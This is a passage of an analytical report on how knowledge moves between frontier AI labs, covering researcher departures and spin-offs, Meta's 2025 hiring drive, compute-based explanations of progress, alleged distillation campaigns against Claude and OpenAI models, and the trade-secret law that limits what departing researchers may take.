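Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of Discovery Loop's investors and also provides its cloud computing. Alphabet also supports several other labs. Its venture arm, GV, co-led a $650 million investment in Recursive Superintelligence, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, and has backed Flapping Airplanes. Google Cloud supplies computing to Ineffable. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round* relayed a report that Alphabet might invest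 in Ineffable too.

An employer loses less from a departure if it owns a stake in the new company. In the earlier example, a scientist's exit costs her employer $45 million and her new company makes $30 million. If the employer owns a fifth of the new company, it gets $6 million back. It still loses $39 million, so it would rather she had stayed. But if she was going to leave anyway, the stake makes it $6 million better off, and it may earn more by supplying her company with computing.

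Investment is also likely to change how knowledge flows. An employer with a stake in the new lab has less reason to fight a departure, and staff who leave on good terms can more easily keep in touch with old colleagues. Investors normally hear how a company is doing, so Alphabet may learn which of Discovery Loop's ideas are working before its competitors do. Known investments of this kind mostly involve Alphabet, though, so they don't show that parent companies in general don't mind losing people. OpenAI has hired founders back from Thinking Machines, which is a less friendly way to recover what they know.

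It also matters which lab the researchers leave. *The Virgin Unicorns*, an article about twelve neolabs, traces four of them to DeepMind and only two to OpenAI. Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026. When researchers leave a company in third place, they may slow it down and so help the leaders stay ahead. According to Infobae, Dean left when the main version of Google's latest Gemini was already overdue.

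### How typical Anthropic is

People who argue that departures keep leads short nearly always cite Anthropic. We should be suspicious of this example because nobody would cite Anthropic if it had failed. Relying on it is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group only by its successful members.

A fairer test is to look at everyone who tried at about the same time. Between 2021 and 2023, former researchers from large AI companies also founded Character.AI, Adept, Inflection, Mistral and xAI. With Anthropic, that makes six labs that set out to train their own general models, and two of them reached the frontier. In 2024 Google hired back the founders of Character.AI, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, and Microsoft took most of Inflection's staff. Two in six is probably higher than the usual success rate, because the list may leave out labs that failed before anyone had heard of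 them, and most founders don't have Elon Musk's wealth.

But the length of a lead doesn't depend on how the typical spin-off does. One success may be enough. Suppose that each of The Economist's 29 labs has only a 5% chance of reaching the frontier, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one gets there is

1 − 0.95^29 = 77%

If each of the 29 labs has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does falls to 25%. The labs compete for the same chips and would all suffer if investors lost interest, so their chances aren't independent and they are more likely to all fail. Still, an OpenAI executive who is sure that any given spin-off will fail could reasonably worry that one of the 29 will succeed.

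The 5% is invented, and people who study these companies seem fairly pessimistic. Ashu Garg, an investor whom Low quotes, expects the vast majority to end up with something only slightly better than what exists, which he thinks won't matter. FutureSearch's central estimates for a first frontier model, meaning one in the top five on a recognised index if the lab releases its models, are:

- Safe Superintelligence: April 2031
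- Reflection AI: October 2031
- Thinking Machines: January 2032
- Ineffable: October 2036
- Discovery Loop: January 2038
- AMI Labs: June 2039

Even the earliest date is almost seven years after the lab's founding, more than twice as long as Anthropic took to set a record. The exact dates mean very little, since FutureSearch's range for Discovery Loop runs from June 2029 to never, and it made that forecast before the company closed its $1.2 billion round. The order is more informative. The top three labs have more conventional plans or more money, and the bottom three are betting on a different approach.

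New labs have some advantages that Anthropic lacked in 2021. They can start from open-weight models only months behind the frontier and use AI agents for much of their programming. But every rival can do the same, and the leaders have better agents. A group leaving OpenAI today would know far more about training models than Anthropic's founders did, but it would also need much more money to catch up.

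## Case histories of researchers moving between existing labs

Founders who leave a frontier lab have to find money and chips before they can use much of what they know. An established company that hires the same people already has both, so its results should be a better test of what their knowledge is worth. The closest thing to an experiment began in the summer of 2025, when Meta set out to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

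### Meta's hiring drive

Meta was well behind at the time. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and VentureBeat reported that Meta blamed bugs. Meta also advertised a high rank for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

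Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by hiring from other companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, in a deal to bring in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to co-lead a new division. Zuckerberg also announced 11 researchers hired from elsewhere. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame. Gurman and Wagner (2025) report that four of the OpenAI researchers signed on one Friday in June.

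The figure often given for their pay, a signing bonus of up to $100 million, comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He was describing Meta's offers to his own staff, so it isn't good evidence of what anyone accepted. But Meta could easily have afforded it. Eleven such bonuses would cost $1.1 billion, and Meta plans capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, according to daily.dev. If the new researchers made that spending even 1% more productive, the gain would cover their bonuses within a year.

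The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, about nine months after the hires. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index and came fourth, while Maverick had scored 18 at its release. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) overstates Meta's progress when it concludes that the company had essentially caught up in one release. On the revised index in use by July, Muse Spark scored 43, while GPT-5.4, one of the three models ahead of it in April, scored 51. The comparison with Maverick is also unfair, because Maverick answered questions without first reasoning at length and Meta had trained it with much less compute than the best models of early 2025 used.

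Meta then closed most of the remaining gap in six months. The table compares its best generally available model with the leading model at each release. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3* (all 2026) and, for October, from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader | Nearest OpenAI model |
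|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GPT-5.4 (51), about four months old |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | GPT-5.5 (55), over three months old |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol (61), under two months old |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra (53), just over a month old |

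Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the index kept changing. An August revision moved most models by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Measured within each row, Meta's gap to the leader fell from nine points in July to two in October. By then Meta's model was ahead of OpenAI's flagship on this index, fifteen months after Meta hired seven of OpenAI's researchers.

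### Knowledge or computing power

Meta might have caught up without the new staff, because its spending on computing rose sharply over the same period. Its capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and it planned to increase this by at least 60% in 2026. Not all of this goes on AI research, but Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about as much electricity as a large city.

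Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives some evidence that size mattered. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on the kinds of task it had focused on in the later stages of training, and on other kinds. At the same score on the tasks Meta had focused on, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. Meta attributes this to the newer model's larger and stronger base model, the version that exists before those later stages. Meta chose the tasks itself, so the comparison needs an independent check.

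But the larger base model arrived only in October, so it can't explain the cut in the gap from nine points to five that Meta had already made by September. More chips for experiments and for the later stages of training might still explain it.

Other labs were catching up too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six labs had a model scoring above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June. One of the six was the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had no comparable hiring drive. Its Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Meta's best model that month.

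Meta had plenty of chips before Llama 4 and still produced a weak model, which is the best reason to think the hires mattered. Thinking Machines had a team mostly from OpenAI but far fewer chips, and it had no frontier model after eighteen months. The two cases suggest that inside knowledge and computing power are much more useful together than separately. But these are only two companies, and Meta also replaced its managers and rebuilt its training software from scratch.

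If knowledge did move, we'd expect Meta to start doing something that OpenAI was good at. The four researchers who signed that Friday had all worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Meta's Muse Spark is a reasoning model. It also completed the index's tasks using 58 million words and word-pieces, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published a method for training one in January 2025. By April 2026 nearly every serious developer had one, and most of them had hired nobody from OpenAI.

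The recruits' knowledge of OpenAI's secrets was also going out of date. Anyone who left OpenAI in June 2025 left before it released GPT-5, and more than a year before Meta matched GPT-5.6 Sol. They may have known some of OpenAI's plans, but they can't have brought methods that OpenAI invented after they left. Meta must have closed the last few months of the gap with its own research, later hires, published work or more computing power. The recruits' judgment about which experiments to run would have stayed useful for longer than the secrets, and may be most of what Meta paid for.

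### Whether the losing labs slowed down

OpenAI didn't visibly slow down after losing researchers to Meta. Its best score on Epoch AI's index rose by seven points from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, then by 11 over the next eight months, to GPT-5.5 Pro. It might have improved faster still if the researchers had stayed. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, with some returning to OpenAI.

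Meta itself is a more plausible example of a lab hurt by departures. Fourteen of its researchers wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the first Llama model, and by May 2025 eleven had left, several for Mistral. Reuters (2025) lists senior staff departures and the poor reception of Llama 4 as problems that had let Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek get ahead. But many of the fourteen had left by the end of 2023, and in July 2024 Meta still released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was close to the best closed models. Any harm from the departures therefore took more than a year to appear.

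In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and was one of the leaders of Gemini, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* cites a Bloomberg report that Jumper had most recently worked on coding tools, an area where Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

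Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop in August. Google had named Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals as the three technical leads of Gemini in 2024, so it lost all three in about two months. Gemini 4 Argon still brought Google close to the leaders in October, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index until Fable 5.2 overtook it in November. Artificial Analysis described Google's releases that month as still speeding up. These results count against the view that a few people's knowledge keeps a lab at the frontier.

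This may only mean that it is too early to tell. Google probably made the main decisions about Gemini 4 while all three were still there, so the effects of their departures might appear in the next generation of models. The arrivals of Jumper and Shazeer can't account for much of what their new employers released that autumn either. Jumper said he would take some time off before starting at Anthropic.

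When a lab falls behind after researchers leave, it may have been weak before they left. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses another top AI researcher* reports that when Jumper left, there were already rumours that Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, wouldn't be competitive. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, researchers choosing an employer consider pay, access to computing, how responsible the lab's leaders are and whether the lab is likely to lead the field. If researchers are good at predicting which lab will lead, the labs that hire them will do well later even if the researchers bring nothing useful with them.

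The theory that departures keep leads short depends on people carrying knowledge from the leader to labs that are behind, so the direction of these moves is also a problem for it. The moves from OpenAI to Meta fit the theory, but Shazeer and Jumper went from a lab that was behind to the two that were ahead. The recruits who left Meta for OpenAI and the Thinking Machines founders who returned to OpenAI also moved to a lab that was ahead. Axios adds that Anthropic and OpenAI can attract people with shares that might rise sharply when the companies go public. A leading lab that is good at recruiting may therefore gain as much knowledge from departures elsewhere as it loses from its own, or more.

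### Why counts of moves aren't totals

Nobody outside the labs has a reliable count of how many researchers move in each direction. Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta*, which software compiled from public sources, lists 51 moves between January 2025 and late August 2026. Another machine-made list for the same period has only 20.

Both counts depend on which moves were reported in the news. Keenable includes only named people whose old and new employers are publicly known, which favours the famous and those who announce their plans. Ten of its 11 moves for June 2025 were to Meta, but reporters were following Meta's recruitment closely at the time and Zuckerberg was about to name his new hires in a memo. An engineer who quietly went from Anthropic to Google the same week would probably not be on the list. Some of its sources are also secondhand, including a radio station's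 website and a cryptocurrency exchange. Keenable is useful for finding moves to look up elsewhere, but its headline claim that half of all moves ended at Meta is not a finding about the industry.

The true numbers are likely to be much larger. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple isn't a frontier lab, and many of the 400 are probably not AI researchers, but the figure covers only one former employer and one lab.

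Two incomplete lists can sometimes be combined into an estimate of the total. Biologists do this with fish, by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For lists of moves, the formula is

total moves ≈ (moves on list A × moves on list B) / moves on both lists

If ten moves were on both lists, the estimate would be 51 × 20 / 10, or 102. But the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a move more likely to be on the other. Lists that depend on the same news stories will share the same famous names, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. They will also omit any move the press didn't report.

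### Hiring a whole team

A company can also hire most of a rival's best people at once and pay to license the rival's technology. In 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character.AI, a chatbot company that Shazeer had co-founded after an earlier stint at Google.

The buyer gets a team that already knows how to work together, and the licence can let its members use what they wrote at the old company, which Discovery Loop's founders couldn't do. The price can be very high. Mint cites a reported $2.7 billion for the Character.AI deal. About 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees went to Google, so the price was around $90 million per person hired, although much of the money went to Character.AI's investors and some paid for the technology.

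After a licensing deal, the old company keeps its name, its product and the staff the buyer didn't hire, but it usually stops competing at the frontier. Character.AI kept its popular chatbot but stopped training its own large models and adapted open-weight ones instead. Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Amazon took about two-thirds of Adept's staff, and the rest kept building software agents. A licensing deal therefore removes a possible rival as well as moving knowledge to the buyer, and could lengthen the buyer's lead if it is already ahead.

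The results for the buyers are mixed. Google had the top model on Epoch AI's index seven months after Shazeer's return, and The Decoder credits him with helping to develop the reasoning approach behind its latest models. But Google already had a very large research staff. Microsoft is a clearer test because it had relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. In August 2025, seventeen months after the Inflection deal, it released a preview of its own large language model, which debuted 13th on LMArena. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited how large a model it could train on its own, so the team may have known how to build a better one.

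The buyer also cannot make the researcher stay after the deal. Shazeer left Google less than two years later. OpenAI could then hire him without paying for a licence, and he had spent that time learning how Google trains Gemini.

### Parties, shared houses and conferences

Knowledge may also leak without anyone changing jobs, but most of the evidence for this is anecdotal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until April 2024, wrote that June that a spy need only go to a San Francisco party to learn AI labs' secrets. He said that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with few checks on those people, and warned that a Chinese lab could offer one of them $100 million. A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff that much.

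Aschenbrenner knew the company well, but he was not a neutral witness. OpenAI had fired him, and he has said that one reason was a memo he sent to its board criticising its security. He was also trying to persuade the US government to protect the labs' secrets, and a vivid story about parties helped his case. He did not name any secret that had leaked this way.

Some researchers live together. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy disclosed a conflict of interest over a grant to OpenAI because its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Nobody in the house worked for a competing lab. Staff of two rival labs could trade secrets much more easily if they shared a house, but living together wouldn't show that they had.

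Amodei has since said, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that Anthropic tells each important training secret to a limited number of people, so that very few of them could reveal everything. This would limit what an engineer could give away through careless talk. But a friend at a party might need only one of those secrets, and a chief executive would naturally rather describe his company's precautions than its leaks.

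People who study AI outside the big companies often complain of too little openness. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a gathering of researchers, company heads and academics in San Francisco in June 2026, where many worried that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs. If secrets flowed freely at such events, the guests should have felt better informed. But the organisers campaign for open research, so the guests probably didn't include many of the engineers who know the secrets. Those engineers may well talk more freely to each other than to academics, much as the steel engineers helped only callers who could return the favour.

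All this testimony is very weak evidence of how fast secrets leak. A useful account would include what the secret was, when a rival heard it and whether the rival used it, but anyone who gave those details would be admitting to a breach of contract. We should therefore expect vague stories whether the leak is large or small. People also remember one surprising thing they heard at a party better than many evenings of ordinary conversation. We would get better evidence by anonymously surveying staff at several labs about how often something they learned from a rival's employee changed their own work.

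## Evidence that rivals catch up without hiring

Two labs that spend the same amount on training compute and read the same papers should end up with similar models, even if their staff never meet. This is the simplest alternative to the idea that departing researchers keep leads short. If it is right, labs mostly fall behind because they have too few chips, and hiring a rival's researchers won't help them much.

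### How much compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and fitted an equation that is roughly

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

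In this equation, ten times the compute raises a score of 30% to about 49%. The period term is the same for every developer, so it measures progress shared across the field. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures how much better a company's models are than expected from their compute and date. The remainder is specific to each model.

The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Dividing this rise by 0.79 converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. Shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

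At the frontier, compute grew far more than that. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. They attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise this as 80% to 90%. The score rose less than the extra compute should have raised it, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

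Companies differ more when we look beyond the best models. Which company developed a model explains 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the sample includes. But a single company can also train two models whose compute efficiency differs more than fortyfold, so even a lab that knows all its own secrets can't use them reliably.

The frontier result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was much better than Llama 2, so the comparison starts from a model well behind the real frontier. Compute at the real frontier must therefore have grown by less than 5,000 times. The compute figures for 16 models, including important closed ones, are a website's estimates. Mertens and colleagues get similar results when they exclude these 16, but the excluded models include many whose leads we want to explain. The equation also places all of the shared progress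 before July 2024, which is hard to believe.

The study relies mainly on one exam, although a mathematics test gave similar results, with compute explaining about three-quarters of frontier performance. The study also excludes reasoning models, which every leading lab now sells, and its data stop in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues found that frontier progress depended less on scale when they added the ten reasoning models they had left out.

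Even perfect data of this kind couldn't show whether departures matter, because a secret that leaks quickly looks like shared progress. Suppose OpenAI found a method in November 2023 that doubled the value of its compute, and every rival was using it by February. Most models released in that nine-month period would benefit, so the gain would count towards the equation's period term. If OpenAI had kept the method secret, the gain would have counted towards its developer term. The 7.5-fold figure therefore combines gains from published methods and leaked secrets, and the study has no data on job moves to separate them.

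A lab that improved after a good hire wouldn't stand out either, because the developer term is a single number for the whole thirty months and a sudden improvement would mostly end up in the remainder. The estimates for the labs we care about most are also very imprecise. By these estimates, OpenAI got about ten times as much from its compute as a small developer and Anthropic about nine times, but in both cases the true advantage could be zero.

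Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest developer terms, equivalent to using about 60 times as much compute. Distillation probably explains part of the size of these terms, because both companies have distilled small models from larger ones and the equation doesn't count the compute that went into the larger models.

### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Labs with few chips have the most to gain from other people's knowledge. Epoch AI considered whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models.

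It gives reasons to doubt that poorer labs can invent faster. They do have a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones. But most of an AI lab's compute goes to experiments, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save more compute in larger models. And junior researchers earn more at the richer labs, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

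Copying helps poorer labs, but it also helps the leaders, who can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its open-weight models. If both sides adopt the same method, the tenfold gap remains. Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just pick up the leaders' methods. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a lab may need many experiments to get a copied method working.

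We can estimate roughly how far behind such a lab should be. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the compute behind the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Suppose that better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, as in the estimate that RAND cited. Together these give

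1/6 + 1/8 = 7/24 doublings a month

or one doubling every 3.4 months. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so a lab with a tenth of the compute would be about 11 months behind even if it learned every new method immediately. If each method took four months to reach it, the lab would be about 13 months behind. For two labs with equal compute, the same four-month delay would produce a lead of less than two months.

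These growth rates are old, and the calculation assumes that the leader invents everything. But it suggests that a poor lab's main problem is its lack of chips, and that stopping leaks would delay the lab by only a couple of months.

Pilz and colleagues explain why a follower can keep making progress without catching the leader. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As chips and methods improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance, but the richest developers use the same improvements to reach a higher level. So a rival can match last year's leader just by waiting for the cost to fall, without learning its secrets.

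The best open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months rather than 11, and many of them come from Chinese developers with much less compute. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was only three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. The gap in training compute may be less than tenfold, since the comparison with Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving its customers. Or these developers may be getting help that the calculation leaves out.

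### Knowing that something works

As in Arrow's example of the heat-resistant metal, just knowing that a rival has succeeded can be very useful. Suppose a lab thinks a new idea has a 20% chance of working and that, if it does work, each attempt to implement it has a one-in-three chance of success. After three failed attempts, the chance that the idea works has fallen to about 7%, and a sensible manager would probably stop. After the same three failures, a lab that has seen a rival's working product knows that the idea works and that its own attempts were at fault. Its next attempt still has a one-in-three chance of success, so it keeps going.

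The clearest example comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier programs. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so the missing details still mattered.

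The academics could try to match AlphaFold 2 because it took little compute to train by the standards of language models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training DeepSeek's R1 took more than a thousand times as much.

Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users, but it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that longer thinking gave better answers. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model two months later and released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

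Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement. That is too fast for Anthropic to have hired someone in response, but the company may already have been working on the same idea or have heard about OpenAI's work earlier. Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project in November 2023, ten months before the announcement, citing people familiar with it who hadn't necessarily changed jobs.

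### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lab that caught up without obvious defectors. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers behind five of its papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country to study or work. Almost a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the people behind its V2 model were all local and that none had returned from overseas. He had an interest in praising Chinese talent, but Zegart and Johnston's findings broadly support him.

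The findings don't completely rule out defectors. A single former OpenAI engineer could have passed on the idea behind o1, and a study of published authors would miss anyone DeepSeek left off its papers. But few people in the study had any American experience, and a year at an American university wouldn't have taught them how OpenAI trains its models.

It is less clear that DeepSeek managed without help from OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. DeepSeek had earlier told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1 that the model didn't learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though its training data came from the web and would have included some AI-written text.

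### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation works in experiments. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples from its R1 model to train smaller models made by Alibaba. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. A distilled model can therefore be nearly as good as the original on one test and much worse on another.

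Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation can't easily take a lab past the model it copies. Epoch AI also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that strong reasoning models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, so copying answers is unlikely to be enough.

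The best evidence that rivals do this comes from the companies that accuse them of it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column below assumes 10,000 words and pieces of words per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

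| Lab | Alleged exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Rough amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's alleged total is small, less than half of the about 4 billion words and word-pieces it used in its experiment with Alibaba's models. DeepSeek could still have gained from using Claude to grade its own model's answers, which doesn't require much text. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, says distillation can help a lab catch up much more quickly but calls the impact of these campaigns "very mixed".

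Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. If this is true, a rival can start learning from a leader's model within a day of its release, far sooner than it could recruit anyone who had built it.

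Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it wants the US government to restrict chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. But others have made similar claims. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In September, three US agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own reports, so their statement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

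Most of the replies have come from China's government. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote its commerce ministry as saying that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment when the news agency AFP contacted the accused companies, and includes no response from DeepSeek or MiniMax. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

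A Moonshot employee made a better argument after US officials accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. He pointed out that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable had also been available for three days in June. Moonshot couldn't have trained all of K3 on Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in the last stages of training, or used answers from older Claude models throughout.

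OpenAI's own accusation against Moonshot has a similar timing problem. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign OpenAI detected began on July 1 and that OpenAI saw up to 16,000 suspicious requests on July 24 and 25. K3 had been out for more than a week by then, so the requests on those two days could only have helped a later model.

One such model may be Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays a report by The Information that Moonshot and DeepSeek both relied heavily on Astra's outputs. DeepSeek released its new model on October 17, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. That would be a very short delay, but The Information's report relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the evidence behind it.

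Anthropic says that its new safeguards have cut the data that rivals harvest from Claude by 90% to 99%. If other leading labs manage the same, we'll have a much better test of whether distillation is the main reason that open-weight models stay close. If it is, their lag should grow over the following year. If the lag stays the same, compute, published research or departing staff must matter more than the leaders claim. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects distilled models to get worse as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

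### The routes ranked by evidence

The table ranks the seven routes by the strength of the evidence that each has helped an AI developer catch up. It omits compute because compute isn't a way for knowledge to spread, but compute could instead explain the catching up attributed to any of these routes.

| Rank | Route | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publication | Labs openly build on each other's papers and open-weight models | Leaders can keep their best methods out of print |
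| 2 | Independent rediscovery | RoseTTAFold and the quick spread of reasoning models | Gossip may have helped with reasoning models |
| 3 | Distillation | Experiments, and the leaders' records of suspicious accounts | Nobody outside has measured how much rivals gained |
| 4 | Founding a rival | Anthropic reached the frontier | It took three years, and most similar labs failed |
| 5 | Joining a rival | Meta recovered after its hiring drive | Meta also bought far more computing power |
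| 6 | Informal talk | Researchers' own accounts of gossip | Few accounts name a secret that a rival then used |
| 7 | Theft | Criminal cases against former employees | No public case links stolen files to a better frontier model |

The order of the top three is debatable. Publication comes first because nobody disputes that it happens, and developers say in their own papers whose methods they used. Rediscovery comes above distillation because the dates and scores for AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold are public, while the evidence for distillation depends on companies' own accounts of who was using their models and why.

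A route may be important even if the evidence for it is weak, because some routes leave fewer records than others. Publication, rediscovery and distillation leave papers, release dates and account records. Anthropic, for example, can count a rival's exchanges with Claude, but it has no way to count its own engineers' conversations with friends at OpenAI.

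## Contracts, lawsuits and secrecy rules that hold knowledge in

A lab can try to keep knowledge from leaving by binding its engineers with contracts, suing them, paying them to stay or telling them less. In the US, companies usually sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Act forbids acquiring such information by improper means, and disclosing or using it without permission. A rival may still work out the secret independently or by studying a product it bought openly.

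An employee's general skill and experience aren't trade secrets, even if the employer paid for all of the mistakes she learned from.

### What a departing researcher may take

Suppose an engineer copies a file of training settings to her own laptop on her last evening at a lab. The file lists how fast the model should learn at each stage and in what proportions to mix its training text. The lab spent $30 million on experiments to find these numbers, and only forty people can open the file. The settings are almost certainly a trade secret, and she has probably broken the law before anyone at her new employer sees them. Memorising the numbers instead wouldn't protect her much, because courts often treat a memorised secret like a copied one.

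A researcher moves to a new lab, where a colleague proposes a method that works well on small models. The researcher has seen a dozen such methods fail on large ones, so she advises against it. Any experienced engineer develops this kind of judgment, and she is free to use it.

But suppose her old lab spent $5 million testing this method and found that it stops helping above ten billion parameters. That result can be a trade secret too, because knowing what doesn't work saves a rival money. She shouldn't disclose it, but she can't forget it, and if she just looks doubtful, her colleague may pick another project. Her old employer will probably never find out.

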